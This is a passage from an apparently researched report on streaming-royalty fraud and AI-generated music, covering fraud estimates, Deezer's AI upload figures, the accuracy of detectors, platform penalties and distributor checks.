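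| Source | Estimate | Place and period | What it measures | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNM | 1–3% of plays | France, 2021 | Fakes that three services caught | Public body relying on the services' data |
| Beatdapp | At least 10% of plays | Worldwide | Estimates attributed to unnamed services | Sells fraud detection |
| RouteNote, on Apple Music | Under 0.5% of plays | 2025 | Fakes that Apple caught | Apple wants to look clean |
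| Deezer | 8% of plays | 2025 | Fakes that Deezer caught and did not pay for | Wants to look vigilant and sells its AI detector |
| RBX's lawsuit | At least $600 million over nearly four years | Spotify | Royalties allegedly diverted | Seeks damages |

A high detection figure can accompany a small loss. If a share *s* of all plays is fake and the service removes a fraction *d* of the fakes before it pays anyone, fraudsters receive this share of the royalty pool:

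*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*)

Suppose 10% of plays on one streaming service are fake and the service catches four-fifths of them. It reports 8% fraud, and the fake plays it missed take about 2.2% of the royalty pool. On another service, only 3% of plays are fake, but the service catches none of them. It reports no fraud, and its musicians lose 3% of the pool to fake plays.

### AI's share of uploads, plays and fraud on Deezer

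AI music's share of new uploads, the figure usually quoted in headlines, is far larger than its share of plays. The table combines Deezer's announcements with ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* and reporting by Dynamoi.

| Date | AI tracks uploaded a day | AI share of uploads | AI share of plays | Fraudulent share of AI plays |
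|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – | – |
| September 2025 | – | – | 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | Up to 85% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (for 2025) |

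These uploads were in addition to ordinary releases. If 20,000 AI tracks a day were 18% of uploads in April 2025, Deezer was also receiving about 91,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation for a year later gives about 95,000.

To find how much of all listening was fake listening to AI music, multiply the last two columns:

- 1% × 85% = 0.85% of all plays
- 3% × 85% = 2.55% of all plays

The upload figure in the headlines is about 20 to 60 times the share of all plays that were fraudulent plays of AI-generated music.

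Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8% of plays across the whole catalogue were fraudulent. Dividing the two results by 8% suggests that AI music accounted for 11% to 32% of the fraud Deezer caught. With the lower figures from September 2025, the share would be about 4%. Most of the fake plays went to other music, as in the Danish case, where the songs apparently involved no AI.

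These bounds are rough. "Up to 85%" may describe the worst month, and Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), published in October, still gives the fraud share for 2025. The count may also miss some AI music. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Deezer admitted uploaders can alter a track to get it past the detector. Deezer would then count any fake plays of that track as fraud on ordinary music.

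Deezer's running total doesn't quite match its daily figures either. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and a total of 42 million by August 2026. The difference is about 118,000 a day in 2026, well above the 90,000 a day it received at the peak. Deezer may also have found AI tracks already in its catalogue.

Deezer concludes that most people who upload this music intend to commit fraud. That may be true, but the 85% is a share of plays, not of uploaders. A few tracks played heavily by bots could account for most of the plays while thousands of hobbyists' songs get none.

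Deezer also raises the fraudulent share of AI plays by not recommending AI tracks, so fewer real people hear them. Of every 100 AI plays, about 85 are fake and 15 are real. If recommendations tripled the real plays to 45 and the fake plays stayed at 85, the fraudulent share would fall to about 65%.

### Do Deezer's figures apply to larger services?

The upload figures are probably similar at other services, because distributors send the same tracks to many of them. In April 2026, when AI made up 44% of Deezer's uploads, Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to Apple Music were "100% AI", according to AppleInsider. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports an AI share of 43% at Tidal over 90 days, and more than 60% on November 6. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) gives a similar figure, but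 it also includes music that people made with some help from AI.

Deezer's play figures may not apply to other services. Schusser put AI's share of listening on Apple Music below 0.5%, and Apple wrote in a letter the next month that it was "significantly less than 1%", according to 9to5Mac. Even if all those plays were fake, AI fraud would be less than 0.5% of Apple Music's plays, compared with 0.85% to 2.55% on Deezer.

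The difference affects estimates of the money taken. If the whole $20 billion market were like Deezer and no service removed any fake plays, fraud with AI music would take $170 million to $510 million a year. If it were like Apple Music, the maximum would be $100 million. Spotify has far more listeners than Deezer, so applying either company's percentage worldwide largely means guessing Spotify's.

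Deezer (2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. AI music therefore reaches ordinary listeners on other services, but its share of plays there could still be very small, because one track among hundreds is enough to put someone in the 57%.

### Who loses the money?

If a service removes fake plays before it calculates royalties, the other musicians in the pool lose nothing. In the earlier example of a $1 million pool, the service would discard the 10 million fake plays and divide the money among the 200 million real ones. Musicians might gain a little, because the fraudster's subscription fees would stay in the pool. Deezer says it excludes every fake play it detects from its royalty calculations. A Journal of Musical Things quotes Schusser as saying that when Apple finds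 fraud, "we take the money and put it back into the pool".

Fake streams that a service misses reduce every payout from the royalty pool by the same percentage. Major labels and stars therefore lose the most money, and musicians with small audiences lose very little.

Fake plays can also do harm that doesn't appear in a royalty statement. People in the business told CNM that they could no longer rely on play counts when deciding whom to sign or book. A musician whose songs attract bots may get fewer recommendations, because bots don't behave like fans. According to McEvoy, David Sandler of Warner Music told a panel that every dollar his company spent on catching fraud was a dollar it couldn't spend on finding new artists.

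Real people listening to AI songs also reduce other musicians' share of the royalty pool. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes musicians' worries about this. If 15% of plays of AI songs on Deezer are real, those plays make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays. This listening is competition, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of fraud. Deezer often cites a forecast by CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that AI could put up to €4 billion of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. That figure doesn't belong in the estimate either, because it covers AI's wider effect on creators' income rather than stolen royalties.

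### Is the loss to each musician trivial?

A single fraudster on Smith's scale costs each musician very little, as his lawyers argued, but musicians lose money to every undetected fraudster at once. The table shows the fraudsters' combined effect in a $20 billion market on two musicians who would have earned $500 and $30,000 a year without fraud.

| Fake share of the plays that services pay for | Loss on $500 | Loss on $30,000 | Loss worldwide |
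|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.50 | $150 | $100 million |
| 2% | $10 | $600 | $400 million |
| 10% | $50 | $3,000 | $2 billion |

The first musician would hardly notice even the worst case. The second would lose $150 at 0.5% and more than a month's income at 10%. The harm to someone who lives on streaming royalties could be trivial or serious, depending on how many fakes the services miss.

Smith took an average of about $1.2 million a year. It would take roughly 1,700 operations of that size to steal $2 billion annually, or about 85 to steal $100 million. The very small number of convictions for streaming fraud is weak evidence against the $2 billion figure, since Smith collected royalties for years before anyone charged him.

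## How reliably can software recognise AI-generated music?

Software can recognise more than 99% of AI-generated tracks if it was trained on output from the generator that made them and nobody has edited the audio. It often does much worse with new generators, and some detectors also mistake unfamiliar human music for AI. At published error rates, a service the size of Deezer could mislabel from a few dozen to several thousand human recordings a day as AI-generated.

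Most people can't recognise AI-generated music by ear. *IncrementDET* (Du, Li and He, 2026) cites a blind test for Deezer in which 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell fully AI-generated music from human music. In *SONICS* (Rahman, Paul and colleagues, 2024), three people judged 520 songs. They identified 66% of the AI songs and mistook 22% of the real ones for AI. Three listeners are too few to generalise from, but every detector in the same test scored better overall.

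Fingerprinting, the method behind Content ID, finds copies of recordings already in a database, so it does little to identify AI-generated music. A new Suno song usually isn't a copy of any existing recording. If the uploader registers it, fingerprinting can find later copies, but it can't show that a machine made the original. To show that, a detector has to look for signs of how the sound was produced.

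### The traces a generator leaves

In many music generators, one model writes the song as a compressed code, and a second, called a decoder, expands the code into sound. The decoder turns a short list of numbers into tens of thousands of audio samples for each second of sound, in several steps. At each step it typically inserts zeros between the existing values, then smooths over the gaps with a small filter.

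*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), from researchers at Deezer, shows mathematically why this leaves a trace. Inserting zeros repeats the signal's frequency spectrum several times, side by side. The original spectrum usually has a strong peak at its lowest frequency, so the copies add peaks at regular intervals higher up. The filters are too simple to remove all of these peaks.

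If a step makes the signal *k* times longer, it produces *k*/2 + 1 peaks, rounding *k*/2 down. A step that makes it eight times longer produces five. Later steps repeat the peaks from earlier ones. Encodec, a widely used decoder, lengthens the signal in four steps, by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2. This makes it 320 times longer in total, which gives 161 peaks.

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training music. The researchers trained one design four times, using three music collections and different random starting points, and the peaks appeared in the same places each time. A detector can therefore recognize a generator even after it is retrained on new songs, but a new decoder design can move the peaks.

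### How a detector reaches a verdict

The Deezer researchers' method has five steps:

1. Convert the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment.
2. Average the chart over time, which blurs the melody and leaves the regular peaks.
3. Subtract the smooth background so that mainly the peaks remain.
4. Give the result to a classifier, a formula that has learned from labelled examples which frequencies point to AI.
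5. Flag the recording if its score is above a chosen threshold.

Other detectors skip the second and third steps and use a large neural network to learn patterns directly from the spectrogram. They can pick up other kinds of evidence, but their results are harder to explain to a musician who disputes them.

If all the real recordings used to train a classifier are classical and all the generated ones are pop, it may just learn to recognize classical music. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) avoided this in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* by using the same songs in both sets. They passed 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of several decoders and saved the results at the original bitrate. This left the decoder's effect on the sound as the main difference between the two sets.

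Their best detector was right 99.8% of the time on clips less than a second long. It also recognized 99.9% of 2,500 clips from MusicGen, a text-to-music model. This test was fairly easy, because the clips came from only 50 tracks and MusicGen uses Encodec, one of the decoders in the training set.

Rahman and colleagues built a larger test from complete songs, with 48,090 real ones from YouTube and 49,074 generated with Suno and Udio. They trained detectors on one version of each generator and tested them on other versions too. Their own neural network, SpecTTTra, needed a long excerpt to work well. With five seconds of audio, it missed 29% of the AI songs and wrongly flagged 8% of the real ones. With two minutes, it missed 4% and wrongly flagged 1%.

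*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* compares these results with those of the simpler method above. The table shows the percentage of each group that each detector classified correctly.

| Recordings | Version in the training set? | Peak detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real songs | – | 99.97% | 99% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% | 78% |
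| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83% | 96% |

The two detectors were tested on different real songs, so the first row doesn't compare them fairly. The last row is more informative. The peak detector was perfect on one version of Udio but missed most songs from another. The researchers suspect Udio changed its design between the two. SpecTTTra still recognized the version that the peak detector mostly missed, so it must have relied on something besides those peaks.

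### What happens when a new generator comes out?

A detector tends to label a recording "human" when it finds no trace of the kind it was trained to recognise, so that verdict doesn't rule out AI. When Afchar and colleagues trained a detector on one family of decoders and tested it on another, it usually caught almost nothing. A detector score of 30% also doesn't mean that AI made 30% of the song.

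Du and colleagues count at least twelve public releases of music generators between 2023 and 2025. They tested detectors on twelve generators in sequence, as if each had just come out, and set every detector so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human music. The detector SpecTTTra caught at most 27.4% of the tracks from a generator it hadn't trained on, while the team's own detector caught 57.2%.

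Their detector improves quickly because it adds a small classifier for each generator. After training on 25 tracks from a new generator, it detected 93.2% of that generator's music and 99.2% of the music from the others. When the researchers retrained SpecTTTra on the same 25 tracks, it detected 84.6% of the new generator's music but only 43.1% of the rest, because the retraining had overwritten much of its earlier training. These tests used five-second instrumental clips, and longer excerpts might give better results.

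Adding classifiers creates another problem, since each one is another chance to accuse a human musician. If *n* independent classifiers each have a false-positive rate *a*, the chance that at least one flags a human recording is:

1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*

If twelve classifiers each wrongly flag 5% of human-made tracks, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 46%. To keep the total at 5%, Du and colleagues set each classifier's false positive rate to about 0.43%, which makes each one stricter about what it flags. They have to tighten the thresholds again for each new generator.

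*MusicDET* (2026) describes a detector that is trained only on real music and flags whatever doesn't fit. This avoids the need to collect examples from each generator, and the paper reports better results on unseen generators than earlier methods. Du and colleagues warn that models of this type can rate unfamiliar sounds as normal and so miss music from a new generator.

### Edited recordings, partly generated songs and cloned voices

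Ordinary edits to music include compressing it, adjusting the sound for a video and speeding it up for TikTok. Afchar and colleagues found that some common edits hardly affected their detector, while others made it accept nearly all the AI tracks from certain decoders as real. The detector still classified at least 99% of real recordings correctly after every edit.

Training on edited examples restored the scores, but Deezer's researchers expect that someone will always find another edit, and they compare the work to updating antivirus software. Deezer sells AI detection, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. Others found the same problem. *The AI music arms race* (2025) covers 30,000 full tracks. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that every detector in that study, including a commercial one,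 failed after simple changes to the audio.

Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, designed a detector to cope with changes of speed. On sped-up and slowed-down songs from Suno v5, it had an F1 score of 0.986, compared with 0.675 for the older peak detector after the same training. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI tracks a detector catches with the share of its flags that are right. The new detector was less reliable with some other edits and needs retraining for each new generator.

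Edited human music also makes detection harder, because a remix and an AI-generated version of the same song can have a lot in common. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) tests whether software can tell the two apart. A detector that can't would be of little use in disputes over songs like "Run Run River", which combined ordinary editing with an AI vocal.

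Partly generated songs raise a question of definition as well as accuracy. In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on human recordings that an AI model had remixed. The best detector recognized AI involvement in every recording, while a commercial one, Ircam Amplify, missed 39.6%. But a musician who used AI to thicken a guitar part may reasonably object to the label "AI-generated". Two other papers, *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) and *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026), look at stems, the separate parts of a recording such as vocals or drums. A label such as "AI drums" would be fairer than one verdict for the whole song.

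Detectors for cloned voices don't necessarily work on fully generated songs. Many were trained on fake singing over real instruments. Rahman and colleagues tested three such detectors on songs generated entirely by Suno and Udio. One had caught 90% of the fake vocals in its original test but caught only 22% of the new songs. Another still caught 87% but wrongly flagged 84% of real songs, which makes it useless in practice. *MusicDET* reports good results on both generated music and synthetic singing.

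Even a perfect detector of synthetic singing wouldn't show whose voice the software had imitated. Someone would still have to compare the recording with the singer's real voice and find out whether the singer had agreed.

### How many human recordings would a platform mislabel?

In April 2026, Deezer received about 75,000 AI tracks and 95,000 other tracks a day. The table applies four published false-positive rates to the 95,000 other tracks. None of these rates is for the system Deezer runs, which could be better or worse.

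| Detector and test | Human music wrongly flagged | Mislabelled tracks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Peak detector, in the Deezer researchers' own test | 0.03% | 29 |
| Peak detector, retrained by Liu and colleagues | 2.0% | 1,900 |
| The same retrained detector, on unfamiliar human music | 5.6% | 5,300 |
| Ircam Amplify, tested by Liu and colleagues | 9.0% | 8,600 |

The service would mislabel about 10,000 recordings a year at the lowest rate and about 1.9 million at 5.6%. The real numbers would be slightly lower, because some of the 95,000 tracks were probably AI music that Deezer hadn't recognized.

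The first three rows use essentially the same method, yet the error rate rises almost 190-fold, partly because Liu and colleagues used ten-second clips. With 30 seconds of audio, the retrained detector's rate fell from 2.0% to 0.66%, which is about 630 tracks a day. The choice of human music also matters. The 5.6% comes from 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, and the detector hadn't trained on anything from that site.

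Several neural networks did far worse on those old recordings. One was almost perfect in the main test and caught at least 99% of the music from every generator that the researchers left out of its training, but it labelled about 72% of the Free Music Archive tracks as AI. A network that treats anything unfamiliar as AI would do well on new generators and badly on new human music, as this one did. It may also have learned irrelevant differences between file collections. Du and colleagues note that in some existing datasets, the bitrate or the silence at the start of a file is enough to separate real from generated music.

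A high accuracy score can be misleading unless the test included human music from a new source. A low false-positive rate on recordings from many countries, periods and home studios would reassure musicians most.

How far a platform can trust a flag also depends on how common AI music is. If AI makes up a share *p* of the recordings, and a detector catches a fraction *t* of them and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the human ones, this share of its flags is correct:

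*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The retrained peak detector caught 97.2% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of human ones. On Deezer's daily uploads, it would correctly flag about 72,900 AI tracks and wrongly flag about 1,900 human ones, so more than 97% of its flags would be right. If a service scanned 100,000 older recordings, of which 1% were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 972 AI tracks and 1,980 human ones, and two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. It could therefore do considerable harm in a catalogue of established artists, even though it works well on new uploads.

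Musicians can lose listeners if a detector wrongly flags their songs as AI-generated. *Deezer launches free AI music detector for users of major streaming platforms* (Terroy, 2026) reports that Deezer tags AI songs and removes them from its recommendations and editorial playlists. A musician who objects has to prove that no machine made the song, perhaps with session files or earlier drafts. Dugelay and colleagues warn that mistakes could cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm". They recommend using a detector's score to help a human reviewer, not as the only reason for an automatic penalty.

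### Watermarks and disclosure

Companies that make music generators can also watermark their output. A watermark is a pattern in the sound, usually too faint to hear, that software designed to detect it can find later. Google, for example, adds one called SynthID to music from its Lyria models. A watermark can be stronger evidence than a detector's score because the company put it there deliberately.

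Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarks could stop most ordinary users from passing off generated songs, but they call the technique far from flawless. It works only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives editing, and the streaming service has software that can read it. Seven of the ten generators in *MUSEBENCH* are open-source, so people can run them on their own computers instead of through a company that could mark the output. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person made the music.

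Uploaders can also disclose their use of AI themselves. DDEX, an industry standards organization, sets the format for the information that labels and distributors send with a recording, such as the title and the artist's name. They can also use this format to state whether AI contributed to the vocals, the instruments or the post-production. An honest musician who used AI for one part of a song can therefore specify which part, while a detector might give only a single verdict on the whole song.

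A field asking uploaders to disclose AI use does very little against someone who lies. Michael Smith's representatives denied to the MLC that he had used AI, and there is no reason to think he would have been more truthful on a distributor's form. The people who put AI songs on Emily Portman's page had already given a false artist name. A disclosure field can still help afterwards, because a distributor can cite a false answer as grounds for closing an account.

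Watermarks and disclosure also can't show whether the uploader had permission. The same watermark could be in a song that a Suno subscriber releases under her own name and in a Suno song that someone else puts on Portman's page.

### Recognizing AI does not reveal fraud

AI music can be lawful. Suno lets paying subscribers sell the songs they generate, and real people listen to some of them. If a hobbyist releases a generated song under his own name and 50 friends play it, a good detector will flag the song even though nobody has cheated.

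The same detector would miss a great deal of fraud. MediaMuv and, apparently, the Danish man used no AI music, and most of the fake plays that Deezer caught in 2025 were also of music not made with AI. Such schemes could continue even if every service removed all AI music.

An AI flag can still help a service decide where to look, since AI music on Deezer attracts far more than its share of fake plays. But the flag doesn't show that any particular song is part of a fraud. A detector could give the same result for Smith's songs and the hobbyist's. Only the data on accounts, plays and payments could show that Smith's plays came from browser tabs on rented computers rather than from real listeners.

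## How well do platforms and distributors stop fake streams and false uploads?

Streaming services refuse to pay for the fake plays they catch, and the more careful distributors check customers before releasing their music. Both measures make fraud less profitable, but the published figures cover only the fraud that companies caught, so outsiders can't tell how much gets through. Honest musicians also lose money or have songs removed when bots play their music, and they usually have to appeal through the distributor that passed on the penalty.

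### Catching fake plays

Spotify defines an artificial stream as one that "doesn't reflect genuine user listening intent". Software can't detect intent, so services look for listening patterns that a real audience is unlikely to produce. Spotify's *All you need to know about artificial streaming* lists warning signs for musicians, including a sudden spike in plays followed by a drop, plays from a place where they had no audience, and a brief jump in followers. A popular TikTok video could cause all three, so a service needs more evidence, such as the account data that exposed the Danish music executive.

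When Spotify detects a fake play, it pays no royalty, leaves the play out of public totals and charts, and doesn't let it boost the song in recommendations. In serious cases it may remove the song. Apple sends labels and distributors daily reports of flagged plays and monthly reports of the plays it excluded, according to its *Stay one step ahead of stream manipulation*.

Withholding royalties works well against the fake streams a service catches, because the money stays with other musicians. There is much less evidence on how many it catches. Katherine Reilly, the former prosecutor who supervised the charges against Michael Smith, said on a 2025 panel published in *This Masquerade* (Soni, Sinner and colleagues, 2025) that one service removed Smith quickly, but he lasted much longer on the next.

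A service could measure its own miss rate by buying fake plays for test songs and counting how many its software missed. Outsiders would find this harder than testing Content ID with private videos, because buying plays breaks the services' rules and any missed plays would take money from real musicians.

Services also keep their fraud detection methods secret. Jon Glass of Warner Music told the panel that services want to reassure labels without revealing too much about these methods. This secrecy makes it harder for fraudsters to adapt, but it may also prevent an accused musician from ever seeing the evidence.

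### Do fines deter fraud?

Spotify has charged distributors for fake plays since April 2024. The distributor FUGA describes the charge as a flat penalty of €10 per track per month. The penalty applies when more than 90% of a track's plays in a month are fake, according to Random Sounds' *What happens when Spotify fines a track for artificial streaming*. Distributors generally pass the charge on to their customers.

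A flat charge per song could hurt someone who spreads fake plays across a huge catalogue. If Spotify flagged 50,000 songs, the bill would be €500,000 a month, several times the $110,000 a month that Smith reported in mid-2019. But FUGA says Spotify imposes the penalty when it detects fake plays "at scale", so a song with three plays a day might never trigger it.

Apple's fines instead rise with the royalties at stake. In February 2026 Apple doubled them from between 5% and 25% to between 10% and 50%, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Music doubles the penalty for fraudulent streaming* reports. If Apple catches a share *d* of someone's fake plays, withholds those royalties and adds a fine of *f* times their value, the fraudster loses money whenever:

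*d* > 1 / (1 + *f*)

When Apple's maximum fine was 25%, it had to catch more than 80% of fraudulent plays to make fraud unprofitable, and at 50% it has to catch more than two-thirds. Fraudsters also pay for accounts, which lowers both thresholds, but the calculation assumes that somebody can collect the fine. Random Sounds, for example, deducts Spotify's charge from the customer's balance, but a fraudster may already have withdrawn the money. The distributor could then have to pay the charge itself, which gives it a reason to vet customers.

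Apple claims a 30% fall in manipulation. This is some evidence that penalties deter fraud, but Apple can count only the manipulation it finds, so the fall could also be due to fraudsters learning to hide better.

### Musicians penalized for someone else's bots

Some musicians have paid these fines without buying any plays. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* describes genuine artists who were charged €10 after their songs appeared, without their knowledge, on playlists that used bots. Another distributor accepts in The Source's *Spotify artificial streaming penalties* that a label "is not always responsible".

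Patra Sinner, general counsel of the distributor Symphonic, once managed an emerging musician. A marketing company offered to promote his songs, and she and the musician declined. The company promoted them anyway over a weekend, and his plays "went through the roof". It stopped after a few days and asked for payment. Sinner didn't know whether to report it because she feared the streaming services would blame her client.

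The 90% rule protects popular musicians much better than beginners. Fake plays must outnumber real ones by more than nine to one to trigger the €10 charge, so a song with 10,000 real plays in a month would need more than 90,000 fake ones, while a song with 50 would need only 451. At half a cent per play, the beginner would then need roughly 2,000 plays to earn back the charge.

Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* tells musicians who object to explain to their distributor how they promoted the song. The distributor then takes the case to Spotify. This suits someone who has receipts for a real advertising campaign, but a musician who did nothing has little to show. She can report the suspicious playlist if she can find it.

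The distributor may not be able to judge the case either. Sinner said distributors receive only limited data, but their customers demand proof. Few people would spend hours disputing €10, but Spotify says a distributor may also suspend the account or remove the music. Neither Spotify nor Apple says in its guidance how many musicians have appealed or won.

Apple calls removal a last resort and says a person always reviews suspected manipulation before a song is removed. It also says it "automatically" removes an AI song when most of its plays are manipulated. Those statements are hard to reconcile unless a person confirms each automatic decision. Someone could also exploit the rule to get a rival's AI song removed, by using bots to generate most of its plays.

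### Spotify's 1,000-play minimum

Since 2024, a song on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Spotify divides the money that other songs would have earned among those that qualify. The rule ends tiny payments, including those to people who upload huge numbers of songs and give each one a few fake plays.

A minimum of 1,000 plays per song a year would barely have affected the plan Smith made in 2017. His 661,440 plays a day come to about 241 million a year. Spread across 200,000 songs, that is about 1,207 plays each, enough for all of them to qualify. He could have used up to about 241,000 songs and still met the minimum on each.

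Honest musicians have less control over their play counts. At half a cent per play, a songwriter with ten songs that each get 900 plays a year would lose about $45 a year. In CREATe's *Spotify New Streaming Threshold* (2023), Joost Poort, an academic at the University of Amsterdam, wrote that the change reportedly affected 0.5% of royalties, or around $40 million a year. He compared it to revising a tax system as people respond to incentives, but said it was obviously not fair to musicians who lost out.

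A minimum play count for royalties can even encourage small frauds. If the minimum is 1,000 plays, someone whose song has 950 could gain about $5 by buying another 50. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) models such rules mathematically and finds that a minimum that is not too high either fails to deter fraud or harms every artist.

### Keeping AI songs out of recommendations

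Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalty calculations, which directly addresses fraud. It also doesn't recommend songs that it identifies as fully AI-generated, but this does little to stop bots, because a bot's owner chooses which songs it plays.

It may help indirectly, since bot streams are easier to spot when few real people hear an AI song. But AI's share of Deezer's uploads has kept rising, probably because distributors send the same songs to other services too.

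Spotify said it would also label AI artists and keep them out of its recommendations, according to The Ankler. This seems to conflict with its 2025 statement that AI disclosures were not about "down-ranking tracks". Musicians who expect to lose recommendations have a reason to hide their use of AI.

### Why a count of removals is not a success rate

In September 2025, Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. Spotify did not say that all of these were AI-generated, though some reports described them that way. It listed mass uploads, duplicates, misleading search terms and artificially short tracks among the tactics it was fighting, all of which are possible without AI.

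The share of spam that Spotify caught depends on how much it missed. If it removed 75 million spam tracks, it caught 94% of the spam if 5 million such tracks remained, but only a third if 150 million did. The number of removals would also rise if spam became more common while the software stayed the same. And if Spotify was wrong about 1% of the tracks it removed, 750,000 of them were legitimate.

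Spotify's removal of 75 million tracks in a year works out to about 205,000 a day, nearly twice the number of new tracks Deezer was receiving daily in April 2025. Spotify may receive more music than Deezer, or its total may include older tracks. The count doesn't show how long the tracks were online or what they earned, which matters because earlier removal protects more money.

Sony Music's figure of more than 135,000 AI imitations counts removal requests, not removals, and leaves out any imitations Sony didn't find.

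Spotify also announced a filter that tags suspected spammers and their tracks and stops recommending them. It planned to introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalizing the wrong uploaders, which is sensible because a prolific ambient musician could look much like a spammer. But like Deezer's recommendation rule, the filter does little against people who generate fake streams of their own tracks.

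### Stopping imitations before release

Spotify's 2025 rules allow a song to imitate an artist's voice only with that artist's permission. Spotify also promises faster reviews when someone sends a song to the wrong artist's profile, and lets artists report these songs before release. The rules give Emily Portman clearer grounds for a complaint, but in most cases she would still have to find the fake.

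Spotify introduced an approval tool called Artist Profile Protection in March 2026. An artist who turns it on can review a song before it appears on their page, which keeps fans from playing a fake there by mistake. But the artist also has to approve genuine releases, and could delay one by forgetting.

The tool is optional, so it is least useful to people who don't know about it or can no longer use it. A defunct band may have nobody checking its page. The reporter put an AI song on Lathe of Heaven's page after the tool came out, though the band may not have turned the tool on. Chow notes that the problem remains on other services. The tool also can't stop copies released under another name, such as "Run Run River".

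Distributors can catch some of those copies with fingerprinting. According to Music Business Worldwide, TikTok's distribution service, SoundOn, announced in April 2026 that it would use fingerprints to intercept unauthorized uploads before they reached streaming services. Like Content ID, this protects only registered recordings, and it would miss a newly generated song.

Universal Music wants distributors to do more. Its list of measures, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*, includes penalties for repeat infringers, checks on the use of names and likenesses, and "chain-of-custody certification", a record of who has held the rights to a song. A check on names might have stopped the fake Emily Portman album, but it would have to allow for real musicians who share a name.

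### Can distributors keep fraudsters out?

A distributor can ask for identity documents before it releases a customer's music. Symphonic pays an outside company for each customer it verifies, and Sinner said some musicians never earn enough to cover that cost. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under an invented name, but they don't show whether the customer owns the music or plans to use bots. Smith was a real person with a career in music, so a check might only have confirmed his identity.

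Sharing information would have been more useful against Smith, who switched distributors after warnings. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, which distributors and streaming services formed in 2023, tries to make such switching harder. It works with the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, a US organization that helps companies and law enforcement share information about cybercrime. Identity Music, a member distributor, says members can use a shared database of "fraud markers" to investigate suspicious activity.

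The alliance's members are competitors with legal duties to their customers, so they can't simply exchange complete files. Sinner said early talks were difficult and that the alliance built a system to collect anonymized information. Anonymizing protects privacy, but the loss of detail may make it harder to tell a fraudster from an innocent customer.

The alliance has continued to grow, adding 12 companies in one round, according to SoundExchange's *Music Fights Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members*. Membership doesn't measure how much fraud the alliance prevents, which is hard to see from outside because there is no public record of the people distributors turn away.

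In September 2026 the record industry's international trade body, IFPI, launched a second effort, the Streaming Integrity Initiative. Its members promise to verify customers' identities and rights, screen music before release, investigate suspicious plays, share information where the law permits, and keep auditing their systems. *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams* (Houghton, 2026) lists 24 supporters, including the three major labels, CD Baby and Symphonic.

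DistroKid, TuneCore and its parent Believe, SoundOn and UnitedMasters were missing at the launch. DistroKid alone delivers an estimated 30% to 40% of new music. A company can check its customers without signing, and some of the missing firms belong to the older alliance. But if the missing firms have weaker checks, fraudsters turned away elsewhere can go to them.

### Who gains from careful checks?

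How a distributor charges affects what it earns from a fraudster:

- **Commission:** a firm that kept 15% of royalties would earn about $180,000 a year from someone on Smith's scale, who took an average of $1.2 million a year.
- **Fee per release:** a firm that charged $10 a song would earn $100,000 from someone who uploaded 10,000 AI songs.
- **Flat subscription:** a firm that charged $25 a year for unlimited uploads would earn $25 from either of them.

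Subscription pricing gives distributors the least reason to welcome fraud, but it also leaves them little money to check uploads. If a customer paid $25 and uploaded 10,000 songs, the distributor could spend only a quarter of a cent reviewing each song before losing money.

These incentives are central to a lawsuit that Universal filed against DistroKid on September 15, 2026. Universal accuses DistroKid of distributing altered copies of its recordings and of flooding services with unlabelled AI music while claiming to be an ally against such music. DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case on December 4. It says it gains nothing from extra uploads because it charges a flat fee (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*).

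That defence is fairly strong for streaming royalties but weaker for Content ID, where DistroKid takes 20% of what its customers collect. DistroKid also argues that Universal, with about 35% of the recorded-music market, would gain more from inflated plays than a distributor would. That would be true only if the fake plays were of Universal's own songs, because fake plays of other people's music shrink Universal's share of the royalty pool.

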